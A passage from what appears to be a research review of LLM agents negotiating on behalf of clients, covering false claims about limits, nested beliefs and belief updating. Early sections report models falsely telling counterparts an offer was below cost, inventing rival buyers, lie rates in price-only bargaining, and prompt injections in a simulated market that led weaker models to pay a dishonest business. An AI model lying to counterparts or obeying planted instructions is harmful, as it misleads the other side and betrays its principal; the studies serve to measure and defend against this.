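A false limit can also hurt the side that states it. In a negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues print in full, a seller running on Claude Sonnet 5 had a cost of 22.4, and a buyer running on GPT-5.1 valued the item at 26.6. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25, then 26, and the seller refused each time, falsely saying that the offer was below its cost. After the first two refusals, the buyer concluded in its private reasoning that the seller's cost was "likely somewhat above 25". It then raised its offer by only 1, to the highest price it was willing to pay. A deal at 26 would have earned the seller 3.6 and the buyer 0.6, but both got nothing.

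The seller's statement to the buyer that 25 was below its cost looks like a lie, because the seller had already worked out in its private reasoning that 25 would bring a profit of 2.6. Erdogan and colleagues say that the example doesn't prove that the seller intended to deceive or that the claim persuaded the buyer. Their caution seems right, because Sonnet 5's actions did not match its reasoning in other ways. In 13 of 270 negotiations between two copies of the model, an agent tried to accept a price at which it would lose money, and in 11 of those its written reasoning had recommended refusing. A model that can accept a deal it has just decided to reject may also state a falsehood without planning to. The effect on the buyer's estimate is the same whether or not the seller meant to deceive.

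Agents also make up alternatives. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models bargain over a house and compared them with people doing the same task. o4-mini invented an outside option, such as another buyer, 7% of the time, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1-nano and 3% for people. This was more common when the prompt left out details about the house and neighborhood. Yet sellers on three of the four models often revealed their true minimum price early, against their instructions. A buyer that dismissed everything these sellers said would have missed the most useful information in the conversation. The models are now well out of date, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that the same models produced both invented alternatives and true minimums.

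False claims appear to be more common when price is the only issue. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate with one another in exercises from business-school courses, and a language model judged whether they lied. OpenAI's o4-mini, at high effort, had a lie rate of 6.4% when there were several issues and 46.8% when there was only a price. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates were 23.3% and 50.4%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent negotiating only a price has little to argue with except stories about costs, urgency and rival quotes, none of which the other side can check. If that is right, the clinic's agent should be warier of what the supplier's agent says about price limits than of what it says about the rest of the package.

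Because this experiment set different models against each other, it also offers some evidence on whether lying helps an agent. Agents that lied more than their opponents captured more of the surplus. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the lying gap was associated with a share about 1.9 percentage points larger. The link is statistically solid but small, and the agents that lied more may also have bargained harder in other ways. Pan and colleagues found essentially no relationship between an agent's misleading or pressuring behavior and its earnings, but they counted different behaviors, including false statements about earlier offers, and didn't set different models against each other.

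Cruder deceptions are easier to measure. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents chose among businesses such as Mexican restaurants. Some business descriptions contained fake awards, invented customer reviews or warnings that competitors' food was contaminated. Others contained prompt injections, text disguised as system instructions that told the customer's agent which business to choose.

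Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although Gemini was partly vulnerable to a strong prompt injection. Prompt injections often led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the dishonest business. The two small models also made payments in response to fake awards and false claims of popularity.

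These claims were about a business's quality, not its limits, and an agent that follows a planted instruction hasn't been persuaded of anything. The results suggest that stronger models could resist blatant manipulation by late 2025. But unlike a fake emergency alert, "25 is below my cost" is an ordinary thing to say in a negotiation and is often true, so a filter for manipulation would probably not stop it.

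### The cost of disbelief

Some claims about limits are true, so the clinic's agent takes a risk if it protects itself by ignoring all of them. Suppose the talks are nearly over, early delivery and training in May are settled, and the supplier's agent repeats that its client can't go below full price. The clinic's agent can agree to full price or insist on the halfway price. The table shows how many points the clinic ends up with.

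| | The claim is false | The claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Agree to full price | 70 | 70 |
| Insist on the halfway price | 85 | 40 |

If the supplier leaves, the clinic's alternative is worth 40 points. The clinic loses 15 points by believing a false claim and 30 by disbelieving a true one. If *t* is the probability that the claim is true, insisting is worth 85 − 45*t* on average. When *t* is above one-third, this is less than the 70 points the clinic gets by believing the claim.

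So the clinic's agent should often act on a claim it thinks is probably false. If half of flexible suppliers bluff, the claim has a 46% chance of being true, and insisting on a lower price would bring only about 64 points on average. If all of them bluff, the chance falls to 30%, and insisting is slightly better than giving in, at 71.5 points. This is another reason to be careful when rating credulity from a transcript. An agent that gives in may have believed the claim, or it may have doubted it and decided the risk wasn't worth it.

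Unreliable messages can also make an agent distrust everything it hears. In *Verification Required*, a receiver running on GPT-5 mini became more pessimistic as the information it received became less credible. Some pessimism is sensible when the sender may be lying. But in a negotiation, it also affects honest suppliers, who then have no easy way to show that their limits are real.

How sure the clinic's agent should be before accepting full price depends on the clinic's alternatives. If a rival supplier had already offered a deal worth 65 points, a failed negotiation would leave the clinic only 5 points worse off than paying full price. The agent should then insist on the halfway price unless it is at least 75% sure that the supplier's limit is real.

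## Beliefs about what the other side believes

When the supplier's agent bluffs about its lowest price, it expects the clinic's agent to believe the bluff. A first-order belief is about what another party wants, such as the clinic's agent's belief that the supplier cares most about price. A second-order belief is about what another party believes, such as the clinic's agent's belief that the supplier thinks the clinic cares most about price. An agent can get one right and the other wrong. For example, the clinic's agent may know exactly what the supplier wants but have no idea what the supplier thinks the clinic wants.

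### Four parties and one question

If the clinic and the supplier met in person, there would be two minds to keep track of. Agents double that number, and the four parties may disagree even about what the clinic cares about most:

| Party | What it thinks the clinic cares about most | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Delivery | It knows its own needs |
| Clinic's agent | Delivery | The brief says so |
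| Supplier's agent | Price | Most of the messages have been about price |
| Supplier | Training | The clinic complained about training last year |

The clinic's agent can't see this table. It may wrongly assume that the supplier's agent has understood that delivery is the clinic's top priority and has told the supplier. If the two principals negotiated in person, there would be two second-order beliefs about that priority, one held by each principal. With agents there can be twelve, because each of the four parties can have a belief about what each of the other three thinks the priority is.

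Most of the twelve beliefs can be ignored. A belief affects the deal only if it influences someone who makes or answers offers, or who can instruct an agent. The supplier's belief about training has no effect unless the supplier put it in the brief, advises its agent during the talks or has to approve the deal. What the clinic thinks the supplier believes matters only if the clinic steps in.

The clinic's agent most needs to know what the supplier's agent thinks the clinic wants, because that belief shapes the supplier's offers. For example, the supplier's agent might conclude from all the haggling that the clinic's weights are 70 for price, 25 for training and 5 for delivery. It might then offer a price halfway between the two figures, the supplier's late delivery date and training in May. It would calculate that this offer gives the clinic 60 points, but the clinic would actually get 35,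 which is below its reservation value of 40.

If the clinic's agent assumes that the clinic's priorities are obvious, it will see this offer as an attempt to pressure the clinic by withholding the one thing it needs, and it may threaten to walk away. If it realizes that the supplier's agent has misunderstood, it can explain that delivery matters more than price, and the two agents can then reach the deal worth 70 points to the clinic and 90 to the supplier.

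### Doubts that delay a deal

Second-order uncertainty can delay agreement even when both sides reason perfectly. In *Uncertainty about Uncertainty and Delay in Bargaining*, Feinberg and Skrzypacz (2005) analyze a seller who keeps naming prices until the buyer accepts one. If everyone knows that the seller is unsure of the item's value to the buyer, theory predicts that they will trade almost at once, provided the seller can make offers quickly and both know that a profitable price exists. Feinberg and Skrzypacz prove that, for a broad class of equilibria, trade is delayed when the buyer can't tell whether the seller already knows that the value is high.

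Suppose a machine costs the supplier nothing and three situations are equally likely:

- The machine is worth 100 to the clinic, and the supplier knows it.
- It is worth 100, and the supplier doesn't know.
- It is worth 40, and the supplier doesn't know.

If deals were immediate, an informed supplier would get 100. An uninformed supplier could imitate an informed one, getting 100 from a clinic with the higher value and quickly lowering its price to 40 for a clinic with the lower value, for an average of 70. But a clinic with the higher value could also hold out briefly, as if the machine were worth only 40 to it. That would save it 60 whenever the supplier was uninformed, or 30 on average. Across the three situations, the supplier would then expect 80 and the clinic 20. These expectations total 100, but the machine is worth only 80 on average, so they can't both be met and some deals must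 take time.

The delay disappears if even the best-informed seller is slightly unsure, because only complete certainty justifies holding out for the full value. The clinic's agent would face this problem if it didn't know whether someone at the clinic had already told the supplier what the clinic could pay. *Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty* (Friedenberg, 2019) shows that agreement can also come late when each side knows all the payoffs but is unsure how the other would respond to a surprise move.

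### How many layers matter

Beliefs about beliefs can be nested indefinitely, so it helps to know how many layers are useful. In *Negotiating with other minds*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) had simple computer programs trade colored chips in a board game. Each player needed certain colors to reach a goal square that the other player didn't know. Programs that reasoned only about the other player's goals did little better than programs that learned from past behavior. Programs that also considered what the other player would infer about their own goals did much better, because they could use their offers to communicate what they needed. In the researchers' earlier work on a one-shot version of the game, deeper nesting brought no further benefit. But these programs traded for themselves, so the experiments don't show whether an extra layer becomes useful when a principal is involved.

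Older tests overstated how well language models follow nested beliefs. In these tests, models read a story and then answered questions about what one character thought another character thought. GPT-4 performed as well as adults in one test, which Ackerman cites. But You, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Belief Nesting* that many of these questions need less reasoning than their wording suggests. For example, a question may be where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the cake's last move, and saw each other watching, the answer is where the cake went. In Hi-ToM, a test from 2023, only 2.5% of the questions with four nested beliefs depended on a different event for each belief.

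You et al. wrote 1,000 questions that don't have this shortcut. Four recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, answered them without reasoning first.

| Nested beliefs in the question | Average of four models | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 62.0% |
| 3 | 43.6% | 58.5% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 36.0% |

With reasoning turned on, the average score on questions about four nested beliefs rose to 60.5%. People got a third of the questions right, but they weren't allowed to reread the stories.

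These tests count only the characters' beliefs, not the reader's. When the clinic's agent is the reader, what the supplier's agent thinks the clinic wants therefore belongs in the first row, where models do fairly well, and what the supplier thinks its agent thinks the clinic wants belongs in the second. When You and colleagues closely examined two open models, most of the models' wrong answers in the second row gave the belief of the last character named. The clinic's agent would make the same mistake if it mistook what the supplier's agent thinks for what the supplier thinks its agent thinks.

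### The second-order question in a negotiation

Li and colleagues asked about second-order beliefs in one condition of their experiment with frozen transcripts. The reader model took each negotiator's seat and said what the other side believed that negotiator's top priority was. Its answer matched the belief it had reported from the other seat 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time.

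The researchers conclude that the agents track the conversation much better than the preferences behind it. They think both sides rely on a shared picture of what was said, and neither has an independent model of what the other privately wants. They add that an agent remains accurate about its partner's belief precisely when that belief is wrong.

Given their own figures, this last claim seems too strong. The reader's answer matched the partner's reported belief in 72.5% of cases and the reader's own true top priority in 68.8%, and the partner's belief was wrong in 48.8%. These percentages are consistent only if the answer, the belief and the truth were all the same in about 46% to 51% of cases. That leaves 21% to 26% of cases in which the answer matched a wrong belief. The reader therefore predicted wrong beliefs only 44% to 54% of the time, compared with at least 90% for correct ones. That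 is still well above the 20% expected from guessing.

The 72.5% also has a simpler possible explanation. A single reader model answered every question, so the "partner's belief" was that model's interpretation of the transcript, and the prediction of that belief may have been the same interpretation. If the messages made price look like the clinic's priority, the model could answer "price" for both negotiators without reasoning about what either of them believed. This shortcut resembles the one with the cake, since both negotiators had seen every message.

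This explanation is close to Li and colleagues' idea of a shared picture, but it makes the result less informative about negotiations between different models. They suggest repeating the test with a second reader. A useful baseline would be how often the first reader gives the same answer when asked the same question twice. A stricter test would give one side a belief that differs from what the transcript suggests. For example, the clinic's agent could learn privately that the supplier's agent has read an outdated order form that puts price first. If the transcript pointed to delivery, an agent that was modeling the other side would predict "price", while one that merely reread the conversation would say "delivery".

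### The illusion of transparency

People tend to overestimate how well others can tell what they are thinking or feeling. *The illusion of transparency* (1998) attributes this to the way people imagine another person's perspective. They start from their own experience, which is vivid to them, and don't adjust far enough. For instance, liars in the study overestimated how easily others could detect their lies.

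Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003), in *The illusion of transparency in negotiations*, found the same bias in bargaining. Negotiators who were trying to hide their preferences overestimated how much they had given away. Experienced negotiators who were trying to communicate some of their preferences overestimated how much their partners had understood. A third study ruled out that people were simply projecting their own knowledge onto others. Both errors could hurt the clinic. An agent may stop protecting a secret it thinks is already out, or never mention delivery again because it thinks it has made its priorities clear.

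Li and colleagues' results may be a sign of this illusion in a language model. The reader said that the other side had correctly identified its top priority in 68.8% of cases, when the true figure was 51.2%. They give no interval for the 68.8%, but with 320 answers the sampling error is roughly 5 points either way. Their interval for the gap between 68.8% and 72.5% runs from −10.9 to 3.4 points. The data therefore can't show whether the reader's answers were closer to its own priorities or to its partner's actual beliefs.

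Even a reader with no illusion might answer this way. If the other side is right about half the time and its mistakes are spread over four other issues, its most likely belief is the correct one, so a reader asked for a single best guess would do well to name its own top priority every time. A better test would ask how likely the other side is to know that priority, since a well-calibrated reader should say about 51% on average.

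Ackerman's game offers some evidence of the opposite habit, underestimating what others know. Models that had to act without reasoning tended to tell a teammate what was in a container even when the teammate already knew and telling them meant losing points.

### Agreements that one side forgets

To reach an agreement, two agents need accurate estimates of each other's wishes, and each must also believe that the other considers the matter settled. Linguists use the term "grounding" for the process of building this mutual understanding. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studies how grounding breaks down between Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

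Two agents shared a supply of resources such as wood, stone and gold. Each had three private projects that needed particular combinations of resources. After sending up to five messages each, they decided at the same time what to buy. If their combined requests for any resource exceeded the supply, both got nothing. The researchers collected 720 games of four rounds each, or 2,880 rounds. They used only scenarios that every model could solve alone with full information, so poor arithmetic was unlikely to explain a bad result.

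When the agents' interests conflicted most, talking raised their joint reward from 18% to 63% of the best possible. Even so, 15.7% of all rounds ended with the agents asking for more than the supply. A language model labeled the transcripts and marked 21.4% of rounds as showing misaligned mental models, meaning wrong ideas about the other side or the shared plan. It marked an agreement as abandoned in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of those that exceeded the supply. Its labels agreed only moderately with human ones. In some cases, an agent proposed a split, the other accepted, and the first then worked out a new purchase in its private reasoning without mentioning its own proposal. The other agent had understood the agreement correctly but was wrong to think that its partner still had it in mind.

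Yao and colleagues then gave both agents the full details of each other's projects, in 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini:

| | Projects private | Projects revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with misaligned mental models | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Rounds in which the agents asked for too much | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Share of the best joint reward earned | 79.6% | 85.3% |
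| Rounds with the best joint outcome | 52.9% | 50.0% |

The information nearly eliminated misunderstandings and raised earnings, but it didn't make the best outcome more common or stop agents from breaking agreements. Broken agreements should do less damage in a negotiation like the clinic's, where a signed deal is binding, than in this game, where promises weren't binding.

When interests conflicted most, two copies of the same model didn't coordinate better than two different models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8% of the best joint reward, compared with 63.7% for two copies of Sonnet and 68.2% for two of GPT-5 mini. So even if two copies of a model interpret a conversation the same way, they don't necessarily coordinate better.

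Outside observers also struggle to spot a false agreement from the messages alone. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) tested whether models could detect hidden disagreement between people who seemed to be cooperating. Giving the models the participants' private thoughts or other private context improved their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by more than 20 points. With that information, even the small Qwen3-8B did better than every model that saw only the public dialogue. This suggests that more reasoning about a transcript can't fully make up for missing information, though the private thoughts may have revealed much of the answer.

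### Who knows what in a group

With more than two agents, each must also work out whom to ask and whom to tell. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 160 workplace scenarios, each with three to five agents that could send public and private messages. In one scenario, a manager, a human resources officer and a finance officer plan layoffs. The human resources agent has to explain the rules without revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave. In a sample conversation, the manager's agent asked finance a policy question, and the human resources agent revealed the employee's leave on the public channel.

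A language model scored six models on sharing the right facts, asking the right agent, getting information quickly and protecting secrets. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the best combined score, 0.62 out of 1. Asking the right agent was by far the weakest skill, with scores from 0.13 to 0.32, compared with 0.44 to 0.78 for sharing. Agents scored this low even though each had a list of which roles were likely to know what. They also asked early or not at all, and got most of what they would ever learn in the first four rounds of conversations that lasted about 18 rounds on average.

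The low scores for asking are partly due to the measure, which counts only deliberate requests. With a basic prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.98 for getting information quickly but 0.22 for asking, so other agents had probably volunteered much of what it needed. Their instructions listed the facts they could share. The supplier's agent has more reason to withhold information than those agents did, so failing to ask would hurt the clinic's agent more.

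GPT-5 scored best when a separate call to the model first listed what each of the other agents knew, what it wanted and what it thought about the agent being advised. This raised GPT-5's combined score from 0.53 to 0.62. For the older GPT-4o, it raised the score from 0.15 to 0.32 and cut the rate of serious privacy violations from 9.2% to 1.9%. The same prompt also told agents to check their messages for leaks, so the gains can't be credited to second-order beliefs alone.

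## Failing to revise an early guess

The clinic's agent begins with a guess about what the supplier wants, and every offer from the supplier's agent should make that guess more or less likely. An agent fails to revise when its estimate changes less than Bayes' rule requires given the evidence.

### How far three offers should move a guess

Suppose the clinic is now dealing with a different supplier, which has few trucks and cares most about delivery. The clinic's agent hasn't been told this, and it initially assigns an 80% probability to the supplier caring most about price, as most suppliers do. It then receives three offers in a row that concede on price but not on delivery. A supplier that cares most about delivery is three times as likely to make each of these offers as one that cares most about price.

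The calculation is easiest in odds. The starting odds for delivery are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and each offer multiplies them by 3:

0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75

Odds of 6.75 to 1 are a probability of 87%. Researchers often use the logarithm of the odds, because multiplying the odds by 3 then becomes adding a fixed amount, and equally strong offers should move the belief by equal steps. An agent that gives each offer half the weight it should moves half a step each time, which multiplies the odds by only √3, about 1.73. After three offers, its odds are 1.30 to 1, a probability of 57%.

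| Offers seen | Confidence in delivery, full weight | Confidence in delivery, half weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 43% | 30% |
| 2 | 69% | 43% |
| 3 | 87% | 57% |

The half-weight agent would need six offers to reach 87%. If a concession gains the clinic 10 points when the guess is right and loses it 20 when the guess is wrong, the concession is worth making only above 67% confidence. An agent that updates fully would reach that level after two offers, but the half-weight agent would wait for a fourth. That offer may not come, since the negotiations that Li and colleagues ran lasted about six turns on average, or roughly three per side.

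A more general formula, usually named after the economist David Grether, covers several such errors. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use it to make language models imitate people who update badly. For the clinic's agent it reads:

P(priority | offer) ∝ P(offer | priority)^*β* × P(priority)^*α*

Bayes' rule sets both exponents, *α* and *β*, to 1. Economists call a *β* below 1 under-inference and a *β* above 1 over-inference, so the half-weight agent, with *β* = 0.5, under-infers. An *α* above 1 gives the starting guess too much weight, and an *α* below 1 gives it too little.

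An agent that updates fully can look stubborn when its changes are measured in percentage points. A fourth identical offer would take such an agent from 87% to 95%, a gain of 8 points, compared with 23 points from the first offer. The two changes are equal on the log-odds scale.

An agent can also be right to give later offers less weight. All three offers follow from one brief, and if that brief gives the right priority only 75% of the time, as in the earlier example, the offers can multiply the odds by at most 3 in total, however many there are. An agent that started at 20% for delivery should then never go above 43%. An experimenter therefore has to know how strong the evidence is before concluding that an agent revised its guess too little.

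### Why an agent might still say "price"

Suppose the clinic's agent has seen all three offers and still reports that the other side cares most about price. It may have given the offers too little weight, lost track of them in a long transcript, or confused an old position with the current one. Or it may be repeating what it told the clinic an hour ago to stay consistent, although it would read the offers correctly if asked afresh.

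Experiments that change one thing at a time can separate these explanations. If the agent underweights evidence, more informative offers should shift its guess further, but always by less than Bayes' rule requires. If it loses track of the offers, adding irrelevant messages to the transcript should increase the error, and a short summary of the offers should reduce it. If it is staying consistent with its earlier report, a fresh copy of the model that sees the offers but not the report should get the answer right.

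An agent can also overreact to the latest message. Suppose a fourth offer favors price by 3 to 1. The table compares three agents, one of which halves its accumulated log-odds before counting each new offer in full.

| Agent's rule | After three offers for delivery | After a fourth, for price | Same four offers, the one for price first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight to every offer | 87% | 69% | 69% |
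| Half weight to every offer | 57% | 43% | 43% |
| Halves old beliefs, full weight to the newest offer | 85% | 44% | 85% |

After three offers, the overreacting agent looks almost perfect. After the fourth, it looks just like the half-weight agent. Reordering the offers exposes it, because the order of equally informative offers shouldn't matter. (An agent that gives every offer double weight passes this test, but it would be over 99% sure after three offers, so the size of its steps gives it away.)

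Cheng and colleagues ran a test of this kind with evidence from historical London criminal trials, presenting the strongest evidence for conviction either first or last. Without instructions on how to update, the models were partly insensitive to the order. Large models' estimates correlated moderately with an approximate Bayesian calculation. The models were judging guilt, though, so the result applies to a supplier's preferences only by analogy.

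### Learning what someone wants from their choices

Some experiments do test how models infer preferences. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), models acted as flight-booking assistants for 624 simulated users, each with hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user wanted. After every round, Qiu and colleagues tested the model on new sets of flights and compared it with a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

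| | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People (48 of the users) | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Asking the models, all of which are now old, to reason step by step didn't help much, and neither did extending the task to 30 rounds.

A flat line in such a test doesn't prove that a model is keeping an early guess. Gemma was barely above chance after the first round, so it may never have formed a guess about the individual user. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a post about the same work, offers a more specific explanation, that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. A model that applies such a rule for five rounds, while the user keeps picking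 expensive direct flights, is making the clinic agent's mistake by failing to revise an early guess, in this case one about the average customer.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tracked beliefs more directly in seven open Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the part closest to negotiation, a model read 50 film ratings from one user, one at a time, with titles and genres hidden. It had descriptions of four types of user and gave a probability for each type as the ratings came in. It also predicted the user's rating of another film.

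Larger models were better at recognizing the type of user, but no better at predicting that user's next answer. On a scale where 0 matches the Bayesian answer and 100 is as far from it as possible, the average distance for user type fell from 61 for the smallest Llama to 45 for the largest, while the distance for the predicted rating rose from 28 to 53. Some distance was unavoidable because the Bayesian calculation used more detail about each type than the prompt contained.

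The other parts of BayesBench concern facts about the world. When models were shown 100 flips of a biased coin, the smaller ones often kept their estimates too close to 50%, while larger ones often became too confident, nearly certain of heads or tails. In medical triage, the models raised 54% to 95% of "urgent" cases to "emergency". If the difference between small and large models also holds for preferences, replacing a small model with a larger one could make a negotiating agent revise its early guess too much instead of too little.

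### Updates that shrink over the rounds

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examined the internal states of three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, as they played three games with hidden information. In the simplest game, the model and a fixed opponent each chose A or B over many rounds, and the model had to work out the opponent's tendencies. The other games were a form of poker and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and tries to blend in.

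The researchers estimated the models' beliefs by prompting the models to state them and by training linear probes, which are simple statistical models that predict a hidden fact from the network's internal activity just before it chooses a move. The probes were more accurate in four of five comparisons, so when the clinic's agent outputs "price", its network may contain a better estimate. But a probe shows only that the information is available, and Sobotka and colleagues found that the models often failed to act on it.

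In round 15, probes could recover the opponent's first and most recent moves from Llama's internal activity most easily and the middle moves least easily, patterns psychologists call primacy and recency. In a negotiation, an agent could likewise give too much weight to the opening demand and the latest offer, and too little to the middle rounds, when many of the revealing concessions happen.

Sobotka and colleagues compared each belief update, measured in log-odds, with the one Bayes' rule required. At first, the updates read from the probes followed the Bayesian ones fairly closely, but the correlation fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the simple game and by turn 3 of the poker and word games. In the simple game, Llama's early updates were about the right size and its later ones were too small. This is the half-weight error, but it develops gradually. Updates to the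 models' stated estimates followed Bayes' rule less closely from the start and also got worse.

Most of this work concerns an opponent's habits, cards or secret word, so it applies to preferences only by analogy. In one condition that comes closer, the prompt described two possible opponents with different payoffs, and the model had to deduce how each would play and decide which one it faced. Accuracy sometimes fell almost to chance, whereas the larger models had exceeded 75% when the prompt stated how each opponent tended to play. Even with only two candidates, working out what an opponent wanted was harder than recognizing a known pattern of behavior.

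### Keeping an answer that new evidence has defeated

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models withdraw a conclusion when they learn of an exception. For example, we assume a bird can fly until we learn that it is a penguin. The benchmark uses invented words for everything to keep models from relying on memory. Each conversation reveals one new fact at a time, and after each fact the model is asked whether a claim still follows. In one type of problem, it is also asked whether the fact strengthened or weakened the claim.

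In that type of problem, GPT-5.1 was right 97% of the time when a new fact supported its current "yes", but only 3.5% of the time when the fact should have overturned it. GPT-5-mini correctly labeled 95% of the overturning facts as weakening the claim but changed its answer in only 20% of cases. Llama 3.1 70B recognized 85% of them and changed its answer in 15% of cases. The bias was usually smaller in problems about categories and subcategories.

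These models apparently recognized the evidence but repeated their old answer, as a bias toward consistency would predict. But when the researchers asked about the effect of the new fact before asking whether the claim still held, Gemma 4 31B correctly labeled only 26% of the overturning facts, down from 97%. A model this sensitive to the order of the questions may not have had a settled view to suppress.

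Reasoning before answering removed almost all the bias in Qwen3-32B. The gap in its accuracy between supporting and overturning facts shrank from 67 percentage points to 1. The share of cases in which it kept its first answer throughout, although the right answer had changed, fell from 48% to 3%. GPT-5-mini also reasons but still had a gap of 67 points. It kept its first answer throughout in only 2% of such cases, so it seems to have revised its answer late more often than not at all.

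Sometimes an agent is right to keep its early guess. In one set of category problems, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of irrelevant facts, and GPT-5.1 did so after fewer than 1%. An experiment that counted only missed revisions would make a model that changes its guess after every message look better than it is.

DERELAB tests logic and doesn't involve anyone's preferences. Another BayesBench test doesn't involve preferences either, but it bears on consistency because it compares taking part in a conversation with only reading. Models judged whether a Reddit poster was in the wrong. They gave a lower probability of fault when they replied to the poster as the story unfolded than when they only read the same events. The bias was strongest early on, and the larger models reduced it as evidence accumulated. The models' own sympathetic replies may have influenced them, but a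 simulator had also rewritten the poster's messages, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the replies.

### Old preferences that stay in the transcript

A negotiation transcript contains every position the supplier has abandoned as well as its current one. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could pick the current value of something that had changed several times. In a simple version of the task, 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 errors were earlier values of the right item. The model was almost perfect on equally long prompts without changes, so it had trouble choosing among successive values, not just handling long prompts.

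Part of the study used dialogues in which people changed their stated preferences for meals, music or ways of learning. Mentioning an old preference close to the question made errors more likely, even when the message said the preference no longer applied. Moving such a reminder closer raised Qwen's rate of outdated answers from 15% to 37%, while GPT-4o gave none in either position. When Qwen and Llama models answered with an old preference, a probe could usually still detect the current one, assigning it an average probability of 82% to 85%.

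Newer models fail only on much harder material. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations and asked about the final state. Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Opus in 18, though both got all 40 right when given a summary of the final state. Procurement and scheduling problems with revised constraints are closer to the clinic's situation. On these, four reasoning models each chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases, and the remaining cases were technical failures such as cut-off answers. A current model is therefore unlikely to lose track of three offers in a six-turn negotiation, but it might lose track of changes to a contract that two companies' agents revise for months.

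The people in those dialogues announced their new tastes. *HorizonBench* (2026) covers a harder case, in which an assistant must infer from a life event that a user's preference has changed. For 200 questions, the researchers cut the history down to the relevant conversations, and the models still failed to infer the change, so forgetting can't explain the failure. The clinic's agent faces a similar task if the supplier mentions in passing that it has bought more trucks.

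### The missing test

None of these experiments tracks how an agent's estimate of a principal's priorities changes from offer to offer. Li and colleagues questioned their reader only about finished transcripts. Its 51% accuracy on the top priority could mean that it kept an early guess, or that it misread three good offers at the end. Asking the reader after every turn of each transcript would show which happened, especially if a second reader answered the same questions without seeing its own previous answers.

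TERMS-Bench, built by Zhang and colleagues, already provides much of what such a test needs. Agents report their beliefs about a programmed counterpart's price limit, urgency and stance. Because the researchers know the program's rules, they can calculate what a perfect Bayesian would believe at that point. Adding a second issue to the negotiation would extend the comparison to beliefs about priorities. Offers alone would be a poor substitute for reported beliefs. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that the first concrete values mentioned strongly influence a negotiation, and an opening price can have this effect without giving anyone a false belief about priorities.

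### Training models to update

Qiu and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training three small models on five-round conversations between users and an assistant. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, which they call Bayesian teaching, the assistant was the Bayesian program, which made sensible guesses that were often wrong in the early rounds.

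| Accuracy after five rounds | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Models learned more from imitating a Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses, than from imitating an assistant that always gave the right answer. The program shows how a recommendation should change as it sees more choices, while an assistant that knows the answer in round one never has to revise it. The improvement carried over to booking hotels and shopping for real products.

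In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the Gemma model trained on the Bayesian program's guesses had learned to update or only to produce similar answers. It agreed with the program 84% of the time, against 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Shuffling the user's first four choices made no significant difference to either model, so neither seems to give too much weight to the first choice or the latest. Replacing one choice with a random one did little harm, and replacing three lowered agreement, as it should. Probes found estimates of the user's preferences in the middle layers of both models, and these estimates were closer to the correct ones in the model trained on Bayesian guesses.

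Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained a small Llama model to choose its own questions and to write down its current estimate of the user's tastes before each one. The model asked a simulated user to compare pairs of films, and after ten questions it recommended a film the user hadn't seen. On a scale where 0 is the user's favorite and 1 the least favorite, training improved the average recommendation from 0.50 to 0.10. Versions that learned only to choose questions, without writing estimates, gathered much of the information but used it poorly. The written estimates also let an outsider check what the model has inferred about the user after every answer.

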